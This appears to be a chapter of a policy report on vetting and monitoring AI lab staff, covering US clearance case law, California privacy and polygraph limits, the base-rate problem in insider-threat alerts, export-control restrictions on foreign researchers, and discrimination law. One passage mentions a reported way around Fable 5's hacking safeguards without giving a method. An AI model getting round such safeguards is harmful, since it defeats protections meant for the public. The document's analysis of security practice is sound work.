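William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, had risen to general manager of a private company that made military equipment. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy ordered the company to keep him away from classified Navy work, and the company had no other job for him. Officials suspected him of Communist sympathies, partly because he had visited the Russian Embassy. Greene testified that he went there to sell the company's products and that the acquaintances the officials found suspicious were friends of his former wife. The officials relied on confidential reports he never saw, from people he never had a chance to question. He couldn't find another job in aeronautics.

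The Supreme Court held in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that neither the President nor Congress had authorized officials to take away a person's profession in this way. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution forbids it, so a president could still grant that authority. President Eisenhower did so within eight months in *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960), an order that remains in force with amendments.

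The order entitles a contractor's employee to a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and to a hearing, where she may bring a lawyer. She may generally cross-examine people who have made statements against her, with exceptions for secret informants. When officials used such an exception, the original order allowed only the head of the department to rule against her, after personally reviewing the case. A researcher whom a lab rejects after its own private screening has none of these rights.

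### Why judges seldom reverse a clearance decision

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base that repaired nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal convictions, some of which he had left off his job application. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board reviewing Egan's dismissal could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had been right to deny him a clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting a person's future behavior rather than judging their character. He added that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials."

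Before *Egan*, some judges were willing to look further into clearance decisions. A Justice Department (1988) brief describes a trial court's findings that an employee had a property interest in his clearance and that the Air Force might have treated him arbitrarily. *Egan* made such findings much harder to sustain. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) pointed out that the case began as a question about what Congress had meant in a statute. Executive officials have since cited it to support broad presidential power over secrets.

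Less than four months after *Egan*, the Court left employees a narrow way to challenge a dismissal. The CIA had dismissed a technician who told the agency he was gay. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the justices held that he could not ask a court to review whether the dismissal was wise, because a statute left that decision to the director. He could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims.

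Lower courts disagree about how far this opening extends to clearances. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, was willing to hear constitutional claims but held that a contractor's employee has no property or liberty interest in a clearance that due process would protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes how a former employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency tried to get the Supreme Court to settle the question. He claimed that the agency had revoked his clearance because of his wife's religion and associations, but the justices declined to hear his case. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to consider an FBI employee's constitutional claims.

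A California researcher who could show that officials revoked her clearance to punish her political views would therefore have a chance in court. If officials had confused her with someone who had unpaid debts, she would have to rely on the hearing within the government.

### What a California lab may ask

California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) the state supreme court held that private organizations must respect that right. A worker has to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion. The employer can respond that its reasons outweigh the harm. The worker can then reply that a less intrusive measure would have worked, an argument the JPL employees did not have.

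The test depends heavily on the facts, and it is hard to predict how a court would apply it to a lab. A company that guards model weights worth billions of dollars from foreign spies has a strong reason to look closely at the people who handle them, but a weaker reason to ask a payroll clerk about her gambling. In 1991 a California appeals court ruled against Target for giving applicants for security guard jobs a psychological test with questions about religion and sex. The parties settled while the case was before the state supreme court, so the decision isn't binding, but it suggests that a security job doesn't justify every question.

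More specific laws would prevent a lab from copying Standard Form 86 in full. California employers may not ask applicants about past marijuana use, unless the job requires a federal background investigation or clearance. Federal disability law forbids questions about mental illness before a job offer, and allows them for existing staff only when they relate to the job and the business needs the answers. California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, but its exception for jobs with access to trade secrets would cover many lab researchers.

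If a lab hires an outside firm to look into someone's character or way of life, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies. According to Just Security, the lab must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let her request a copy of the report. An employer that violates the act may owe her $10,000 even if she cannot prove she lost any money.

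### Lie detectors

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even suggest a lie-detector test. Its national-security exemptions allow the federal government to test, for counterintelligence, employees of Pentagon contractors and employees of certain other contractors with access to top-secret information. These exemptions don't allow a lab to test its own staff, even if the lab has a defense contract.

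A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have reasonable grounds to suspect her. The employer cannot dismiss her solely because of the result or her refusal. A company that found a hidden recorder in a conference room might be able to use this exemption, but it could not give every researcher an annual polygraph.

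The government has more freedom to test people who want clearances. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator may not reject an applicant solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart, but will normally reject one who refuses a required polygraph test.

### Should a candidate see a counterintelligence report?

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can stop companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. He objected to the candidate's right to a copy of the report, saying a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." He has a point, because the report could reveal an informant or show a spy which of her contacts had attracted attention.

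The case for disclosure is that secret files contain mistakes that often only the person concerned can spot. She may know, for example, that a suspicious payment was a gift from her grandmother, or that the man in the report merely shares her brother's name. Greene had innocent explanations for his embassy visits, but he could not question the people whose statements officials held against him.

To resolve the conflict, Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws only for defined, sensitive AI jobs. This would be narrower than exempting whole companies, but it might not be enough. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting her because of it. The act's exemption for national-security investigations covers only federal agencies, so Congress would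 have to amend that act too.

Labs may also have less need for the change than Lyons's testimony suggests. ICRAA's main duties apply to reports from outside firms, and the largest labs have been hiring counterintelligence staff who could do the research themselves. Even for outside reports, the act generally lets the firm withhold the names of people it interviewed.

If Congress overrides the right to a copy, it should require labs to give candidates a statement of reasons. Defense contractors' employees already receive one that is as detailed as national security permits. Without a similar rule, a researcher at a private lab would have fewer rights than a contractor's engineer who works on nuclear submarines. The rule would protect informants and still let a candidate correct a simple mistake.

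### Three jobs at one lab

Under most proposals to vet AI workers, scrutiny is supposed to rise with access. A lab might employ an engineer who maintains its billing software, an evaluator who tests whether unreleased models can help someone build a biological weapon, and a systems engineer who can move the raw weights. Just Security's plan, designed for foreign staff, and the SL5 draft, which covers everyone, would treat these three as follows. The draft doesn't use these job titles, so their places in its five tiers are estimates.

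| Role | Just Security's plan | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | Check of immigration status and government watch lists | Private SF-86, repeated every 18 months; standard nondisclosure agreement; notice of monitoring |
| Weapons evaluator | Also a review of regular travel to certain countries and of personal, business and financial ties there | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs; perhaps travel notices and interviews |
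| Person who can move weights | Also a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a judgment based on SEAD 4 | Also special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving; screening every 13 months |

Suppose each of the three owes $60,000 on credit cards. Under Just Security's plan, only the systems engineer would have to tell the lab, because only in her case could financial pressure lead to the loss of a model. Under the SL5 draft, all three would probably have to tell the lab. Both schemes apply more scrutiny to workers with more access, but at the outset the SL5 draft requires more of workers in its least sensitive roles than Just Security's plan requires of the evaluator.

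Model evaluators are the hardest case. Just Security would give them more scrutiny because a model's answers during a test could be export-controlled information. But evaluators are also among the people most likely to discover that a model is dangerous, so a lab that used vetting to get rid of awkward employees would do particular harm by removing them.

### Does scrutiny really rise with access?

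The government's system only partly matches scrutiny to the sensitivity of the position. Investigations go deeper for more sensitive positions, and Top Secret holders must report more events than Secret holders. But SEAD 4 sets the same standard for both groups, and for people in "sensitive" positions who never see classified information. The five-year questionnaire update is also the same at every level.

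The minimum level of scrutiny has also tended to rise. The JPL employees had worked for years without federal background checks before the government extended the checks to them, though their jobs were still non-sensitive. The Performance Accountability Council plans to offer continuous vetting for low-risk positions by September 2027 and to enroll the whole federal workforce, including contractors, a year later.

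How an employer labels jobs also affects who gets vetted. The Navy classified every job at Egan's base as sensitive, so Egan, a laborer, needed a clearance even though the base didn't let him board a submarine while his investigation was pending. An AI lab could likewise declare its whole research building sensitive. It might do so in good faith, since ideas are harder to confine than model weights. Former OpenAI staff said most engineers there could open most of the code. At a company like that, a rule that ties vetting to access would put nearly everyone in a high tier.

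Graduated vetting therefore works best if a lab first reduces what each person can access, so that only a few people need to fill out the long questionnaire. A lab that skips this step may intrude needlessly on candidates' privacy and drive good ones away. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting.

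## What may be monitored at work, and does monitoring catch insiders?

Once a worker has her badge, a lab learns about her mostly from the systems she uses. American law lets a private employer record nearly everything she does on company equipment if it tells her first. It is much less clear whether the recording catches spies, because spies are rare and ordinary workers often do unusual things.

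### How the monitoring works

The simplest tool is the access log. When a researcher opens a file, signs in to a server or taps her badge at a door, a computer records her name, the time and usually the device. Nobody has to read these records as they are made, because an investigator can search them later, for instance to list everyone who opened a leaked document. The records also show when she comes and goes and, combined with her calendar, whom she meets. If the company keeps its whistleblower policy on the intranet, the log may show that she read it and when.

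Data-loss prevention software inspects data leaving a company's systems. Security staff label the files they want to protect or give the software patterns to match, such as stretches of source code. When the researcher attaches, uploads or prints something, the software checks it for those labels or patterns and then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. Because most web traffic is encrypted, many companies install their own certificate on staff laptops so that the software can decrypt and inspect the traffic. A company that does this may be able to read what she writes to a lawyer or a reporter from her personal webmail, even if it contains no secrets.

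Other software scores behavior. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report on nuclear sites for the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how it works. The system combines records of movement, building access, network use and messages, builds a baseline of normal activity, and flags large departures for a human to review. Downloading ten times the usual number of files would count as a departure, but so might working at night after the birth of a child, or reading another team's safety tests out of worry about a model. Baweja and colleagues warn that such systems may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behavior as suspicious, and that someone could use them for harassment or retribution.

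AI labs can also monitor the prompts that staff type into internal models, keeping each question, any attached files and the answer. Prosecutors' account of what Abdulrahman Alfozan looked up in OpenAI's internal AI tool presumably came from such records. Prompts can reveal far more than search terms because people explain themselves to a chatbot. A researcher might discuss her depression with one, or ask it to interpret a clause in her contract or help her draft a complaint about a safety test.

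A lab can also use a model to look for leakers among its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool reportedly finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker. Most of the people on a list of those with access would be innocent. An investigator who narrowed the list by looking for staff who had criticized management would be using their opinions as evidence.

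### What American law allows

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting other people's calls and messages or breaking into stored ones. Its main exception is consent, and under federal law one party's consent is normally enough. Employers get it through a policy that staff accept on their first day or a notice shown at login. Another exception lets a company that runs its own email system read the messages stored there. Neither exception would normally let an employer use a password saved on a work laptop to open a worker's private email account.

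California law is stricter and requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording. A lab that wanted to record a researcher's phone call with a journalist would need consent from both of them.

Workers can lose the confidentiality of legal advice by seeking it on their employer's systems. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer from her work account were not privileged, because the company had warned staff that it might inspect their messages. The court compared the emails to talking loudly with a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open. A year earlier, New Jersey's supreme court had ruled in favor of privilege for an employee who wrote to her lawyer through personal webmail on a company laptop. A researcher who wants legal advice about reporting a danger would be safer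 using her own phone, off the office network.

Federal labor law forbids employers to spy on workers who are organizing, or to give the impression of doing so. The law covers most private employees below the rank of supervisor, whether or not they have a union. An employer that logs everyone's messages doesn't break this law merely because some messages concern a union, but it probably would if it searched the log for organizers. Whistleblower statutes punish retaliation for contacting a regulator, but generally don't stop a company from recording an employee's visit to the regulator's website.

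Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of larger companies the same data rights as customers. An employer must tell them what kinds of personal information it collects and why, and they may ask to see, correct or delete it. But when a worker asks for her specific records, the company can leave out data generated to help ensure "security and integrity," and it may refuse to delete information it needs for that purpose. A researcher could therefore learn that her lab collects her browsing history without learning that its monitoring software has given her a high risk score.

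California regulations that took effect in January 2026 require companies to assess privacy risks before using automated tools to draw conclusions about workers from systematic observation. Further rules, due to apply from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions such as dismissal. The 2027 rules would not apply to a lab whose analysts properly review each alert before anyone acts on it.

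### What European law asks

A lab with staff in Britain or the European Union must justify its monitoring as well as announce it. The leading case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer in charge of sales, who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use of company equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

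In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero." National courts now have to consider six questions:

- Did the employer tell the worker beforehand that it might monitor her messages, and how?
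- How far did the monitoring go? Reading messages is more intrusive than noting that someone sent them, and it matters how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results.
- Did the employer have legitimate reasons, and were they strong enough to justify reading the content?
- Would a less intrusive method have worked?
- What happened to the worker as a result, and did the employer use the results for the purpose it had stated?
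- Were there safeguards, above all against reading content without prior notice?

An employer can fall short on one of these and still win. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager filmed cashiers with hidden cameras without telling them. The court accepted this because he had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for only ten days. On that reasoning, a London lab that found someone had copied its model weights would have a good case for reading the messages of the few people who could have done it, but a poor one for having a model read everyone's messages all year.

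Under European data-protection law, an employee's consent rarely counts as freely given, because she depends on the employer for her job. A login notice therefore does little to justify monitoring in Paris, though it resolves most of the legal question in San Francisco.

### How Google found Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding's thefts from Google are the best public test of these tools at a company that trains frontier models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from company files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and then uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also let a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to his US office, so he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

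Google did detect a later batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as proof of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. In late December, the company learned that he had presented his startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

The evidence had been in Google's logs for more than a year, but the company found it only after news from outside the network gave investigators a reason to look. One case can't show how well monitoring works in general, since companies seldom publicize the thefts they stop. But this one suggests that records are more useful for reconstructing what a suspect did than for identifying the suspect among thousands of colleagues.

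### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom five are malicious. Its software flags 90 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, which would be an impressive performance. The expected results are:

- correct flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false flags: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- share of flags that are correct: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8 percent

About eleven of every twelve people flagged are therefore innocent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost nobody in a group is guilty, even a small error rate among the innocent flags more innocent people than there are guilty people.

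The effect of a 1 percent false-flag rate also depends on how often the software judges each worker. If it does so every month and its errors are independent, an innocent worker has about an 11 percent chance of at least one false flag in a year, and the lab will have flagged more than 550 innocent people. In practice the errors would probably cluster on people with unusual habits, so fewer innocent workers would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

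*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, includes a similar calculation. The calculation assumes 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test that would rate a random liar as more deceptive than a random truthful person 90 percent of the time. The council considered this more accurate than real polygraph screening. An agency can make the test strict enough to catch most spies or lenient enough to clear most innocent people.

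| | Lab software | Polygraph, strict | Polygraph, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious insiders | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Insiders flagged | 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Insiders missed | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people flagged | 50 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 0.5% | 5% |

In all three columns, one person in a thousand is malicious. The lab software does better only because the example assumes it has both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate, and nobody has shown that real software achieves both.

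The evidence for the polygraph is poor. The National Research Council estimated its accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. In those studies, the test could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who had not learned to beat it. In screening, examiners ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, and the council concluded that the test is almost certainly less accurate for that purpose. It judged the test too inaccurate for the Energy Department to rely on in screening its staff.

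By the same arithmetic, flags are more reliable when a lab is investigating a known incident. If a lab knows that one of 20 people copied a file, a method with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms would produce, on average, 0.9 correct flags and 0.19 false ones, so about 83 percent of flags would be right. The same method does better here because the group contains one culprit in 20 people instead of one in a thousand.

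More accurate software could in principle solve the problem. If the false-alarm rate fell to one in 10,000, our lab would expect only half a false flag on average, and 90 percent of flags would be right. AI models have improved a great deal since the nuclear report of September 2025, and a model that understands the context of a message might well raise fewer false alarms than software that counts downloads. But to confirm a 90 percent detection rate, a lab would need dozens of known spies to test the software on. Baweja and colleagues note that researchers use proxy measures instead, which may not reflect real performance. They conclude that AI should not be used to predict insider threats, only to give information to human evaluators.

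### Flags as a starting point

Defenders of monitoring can answer that a flag only starts an inquiry. A security team at a company of 5,000 could easily handle fifty-five flags a year, or about one a week, and catching four or five real spies would be worth a lot of wasted effort. The National Research Council itself advised that if agencies use polygraph screening, a failed test should trigger further investigation and never be the sole basis for action against an employee.

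The value of human review depends on what the investigator can check. If the software flags an upload, she can open the file, see that it is a tax return and close the case within minutes. If it gives an employee a high score for disgruntlement, she has nothing so specific to check and may read months of his private messages without clearing him. Human review can also become a formality. Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people rely too heavily on AI systems, even when the output is wrong, and they doubt that software can ever reliably score a person's overall trustworthiness.

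The other defense of monitoring is that it may deter spying even if it catches few spies. The council thought it likely that polygraph screening deters some violations and prompts some confessions, because people believe it works. But it warned that officials who share that belief may relax other precautions.

Better evidence of deterrence comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff at the till. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior, not because owners replaced them. A waiter who pockets cash on impulse is easier to deter than an agent trained and paid by a foreign government, but many insiders are more like the waiter.

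Deterrence also affects lawful conduct. A researcher who believes the company reads everything may decide not to copy a secret file and, for the same reason, not to write to a union or a journalist. The second decision is an example of the chilling effect, which security dashboards don't show.

The rarity of espionage is another reason to expect monitoring to fall on dissenters. The National Research Council pointed out that unauthorized disclosures, including pillow talk, are probably far more common than espionage. If software looks for both, its alerts about leaks will therefore be correct more often than its alerts about spying. A lab that buys it to stop foreign spying may find that most of its confirmed cases are employees who talked to a friend or the press.

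### What monitoring does to the people watched

The research mostly suggests that monitoring makes workers' general behavior slightly worse. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored workers were more likely to admit to things like taking unapproved breaks or stealing office equipment. The survey couldn't show whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking, since employers with a theft problem are more likely to install cameras. The researchers then ran an experiment with another 200 employees, in which they told half that they were under electronic surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those told they were monitored cheated more. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of agency, in which people who feel controlled also feel less responsible for what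 they do. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

A broader review, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), found a very small effect in the same direction. It combined 70 samples from earlier studies, 11 of which, with 2,815 people in all, measured counterproductive behavior such as loafing online or breaking company rules. The correlation between monitoring and this behavior was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so monitoring accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences between workers. Monitoring also went with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, and had no measurable relationship with performance. Nearly all the evidence on misconduct came from field studies, and it relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues.

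*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers have better attitudes toward their jobs when employers monitor openly and less invasively. The version later published in *Personnel Psychology*, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and found that monitoring raises stress, whatever its form.

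*Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen et al., 2025), a survey of 3,089 Dutch employees, found that people under heavier electronic monitoring felt less recognized at work. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues had no such association. A survey cannot prove that electronic monitoring caused the feeling, but the difference is relevant to labs because alert colleagues also improve security.

### Support as a security measure

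Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed that idea in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They argued that security programs rely too heavily on constraining and watching staff, and examined three things that might motivate people to protect their employer: job engagement, good relationships with coworkers, and the belief that the organization supports them. They used case studies of insider incidents and a small survey of organizations with insider-threat programs. Perceived support had the clearest link with less misconduct. The work was exploratory, and well-run companies may have fewer problems of every kind, so it doesn't prove that better management prevents espionage.

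*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports an experiment that gives the general idea some causal support. The researchers hired people for short online jobs that offered a chance to cheat, and found that telling them about the employer's values reduced misconduct. An AI lab can most obviously support its employees by acting on their warnings. Employees who spent years telling OpenAI's leaders about weak security were helping its insider-threat program, and a lab that ignores such people gives them less reason to continue.

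### From call centers to AI labs

Most field studies of monitoring took place in call centers, where employers count calls and time breaks. AI researchers have far more freedom in how they work and can more easily find other jobs, so intrusive monitoring might drive away more staff at a lab than at a call center. But many researchers believe that foreign spies are after their work, and some have asked for tighter security. They may well accept a log of who accesses the model weights as fair, and Thiel's results suggest that perceived fairness reduces the harm from monitoring.

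These studies measured slacking, petty theft and cheating on small tasks. They did not measure espionage, which is too rare for a survey or an experiment to capture, so they don't show that monitoring a lab creates spies. The studies better support the worry that monitoring creates stress and a little more everyday rule-breaking, which matters for security because a careless employee can do as much damage as a disloyal one.

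The comparison with nuclear sites fits AI labs better. Both fields have very few known cases to learn from and a great deal to lose from missing one. Nuclear sites also keep accounts of their material, and Baweja and colleagues describe software that looks for suspicious gaps or movements in those accounts. They recommend keeping that data separate from the evaluation of staff. Labs can track model weights in a similar way, by recording every copy and transfer without reading anyone's messages. Algorithmic insights can't be tracked this way, so the pressure to monitor conversations is greatest for them, even though monitoring is least able to protect them.

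## Can workers be excluded for their nationality, contacts or memberships?

Monitoring responds to something a worker does, but in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep some of its staff away from its newest models because of their immigration status alone.

### The June 2026 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a license before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any "foreign person," wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered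 its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed the trigger was a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Neither explanation involved misconduct by staff.

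In export law, the term "foreign person" does not cover green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* traced a rumor that the order had shut out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, and found that his green card exempted him. Under the letter, a Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore keep working with the models, while a Canadian on a work visa could not.

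The government backed down in two steps. On June 26 a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, but kept the limits on Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both.

Lawyers doubted that he had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that lets officials inform a company that certain exports need a license because foreign military intelligence might obtain them. The department often sends chip makers such private letters about particular buyers in China, but *Legal Considerations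 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), on Just Security, calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

These doubts help customers more than staff. An engineer who only types questions into a finished model is in much the same position as a customer. But an engineer who reads the source code or learns how to train the model receives the kind of information that export law has covered for decades, though the government would still have to decide to control it.

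### How many people a ban would affect

The letter alarmed other labs because officials had already discussed a broader restriction. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that they had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but that the idea was left out of an executive order issued in early June because the industry objected. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff the company had argued forcefully with the government for the freedom to hire from anywhere.

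Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that as of July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This is the usual measure of how much talent labs would lose under such a ban, but it includes naturalized citizens and green-card holders, whom the ban wouldn't exclude. Nobody has published the number of foreign persons at each lab.

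MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, cited by Just Security, is a newer count based only on education. In 2024, 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS and other top AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent work at US institutions. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals would therefore affect a large and growing part of the field, and China is trying to recruit the same people.

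### How a deemed export works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, administers the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, revealing a technology to a foreign worker in the United States requires a license if sending it to her country would require one. Describing the technology in conversation or letting her see it on a screen can count as revealing it. The rule doesn't apply to published information or to basic research that scientists ordinarily publish.

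A worker's nationality under export rules depends on which agency controls the technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the person's most recent citizenship. In an example from its *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian engineer becomes a British citizen while keeping his Indian citizenship, and BIS treats him as British. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, count every citizenship a person has ever held. A researcher who left China as a child and became Canadian is therefore Canadian under BIS's rules, but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR.

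To get an export license for a foreign worker, an employer must disclose much of her personal history. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allows only one person per application. The employer must provide her passport, visa, birthplace, education, jobs, publications and any military service, including compulsory service, and explain any gaps in her résumé. It must also describe what she will do with the technology and how it will limit her access to that technology. BIS's general policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion. The employer must then report her immigration status each year and, if she leaves, why she left and where she went, if it knows. These duties end when she gets a green card.

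Companies manage these rules through a technology control plan, a written procedure that determines who may see which controlled technology. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt such plans and also log what people ask internal models and what the models answer. Logging who opened which file is enough in a factory, but an internal model can produce controlled information that is in no file. Although the plan is meant to keep foreign researchers employed, this logging would extend the prompt monitoring that can expose a worker's health or legal worries.

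Most staff would never need a license under such a plan. The hardest cases involve Chinese nationals whose work relates to weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists China among eight countries for which the State Department's policy is to deny exports of military items. A lab testing whether a model can help design a weapon can't know in advance whether the model's answer will count as military data. Just Security says labs may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of some of those tests, but argues that these workers should still have access to models generally.

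### What discrimination law forbids

Export rules limit what a company may show a worker but don't restrict whom it may hire. Companies often confuse the two. In *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the Department of Justice tells employers not to reserve jobs for citizens merely because the work involves controlled technology. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer generally may not hire or fire based on citizenship unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The department settled with General Motors after the company required green-card holders to produce foreign passports as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people granted asylum on export-control grounds, but it dropped the case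 in 2025.

The act's ban on citizenship discrimination protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most newer green-card holders. It does not protect people on temporary work visas, the group that export controls affect. They must rely on other laws, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin. Staff of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2004), which enforces Title VII, wrote in an informal letter that the statute allows citizenship requirements unless their purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A lab that refused everyone on a work visa might therefore comply with Title VII, but a lab that refused only Chinese citizens would be less likely to. Some courts also read a civil rights law of 1866 as forbidding private employers to discriminate against noncitizens.

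Title VII has a security exception, but it applies only if the security requirement comes from a statute or executive order. A lab that invents its own nationality rule can't use the exception. The June 2026 presidential memorandum offering labs help with vetting probably doesn't supply such a requirement, because companies can decline the help. A voluntary program gives a lab less legal protection for excluding people than a compulsory one would, so cautious company lawyers may prefer compulsion.

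British law is stricter about nationality itself. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so a London lab that excluded Chinese citizens would be discriminating directly. The act permits measures to safeguard national security only if they are proportionate. A British subsidiary that complied with an American order covering foreign persons "wherever located" could therefore have to defend itself before an employment tribunal in London.

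### Judging contacts instead of passports

There is a serious case for excluding people by nationality. A state can threaten a researcher's parents if they live within its reach, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. A nationality rule is also easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to read a researcher's mail. But citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to this pressure, because a researcher who becomes an American citizen may still have parents in China. A ban on Chinese staff would also not have excluded the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, and American-born spies have done some of the worst damage to US intelligence.

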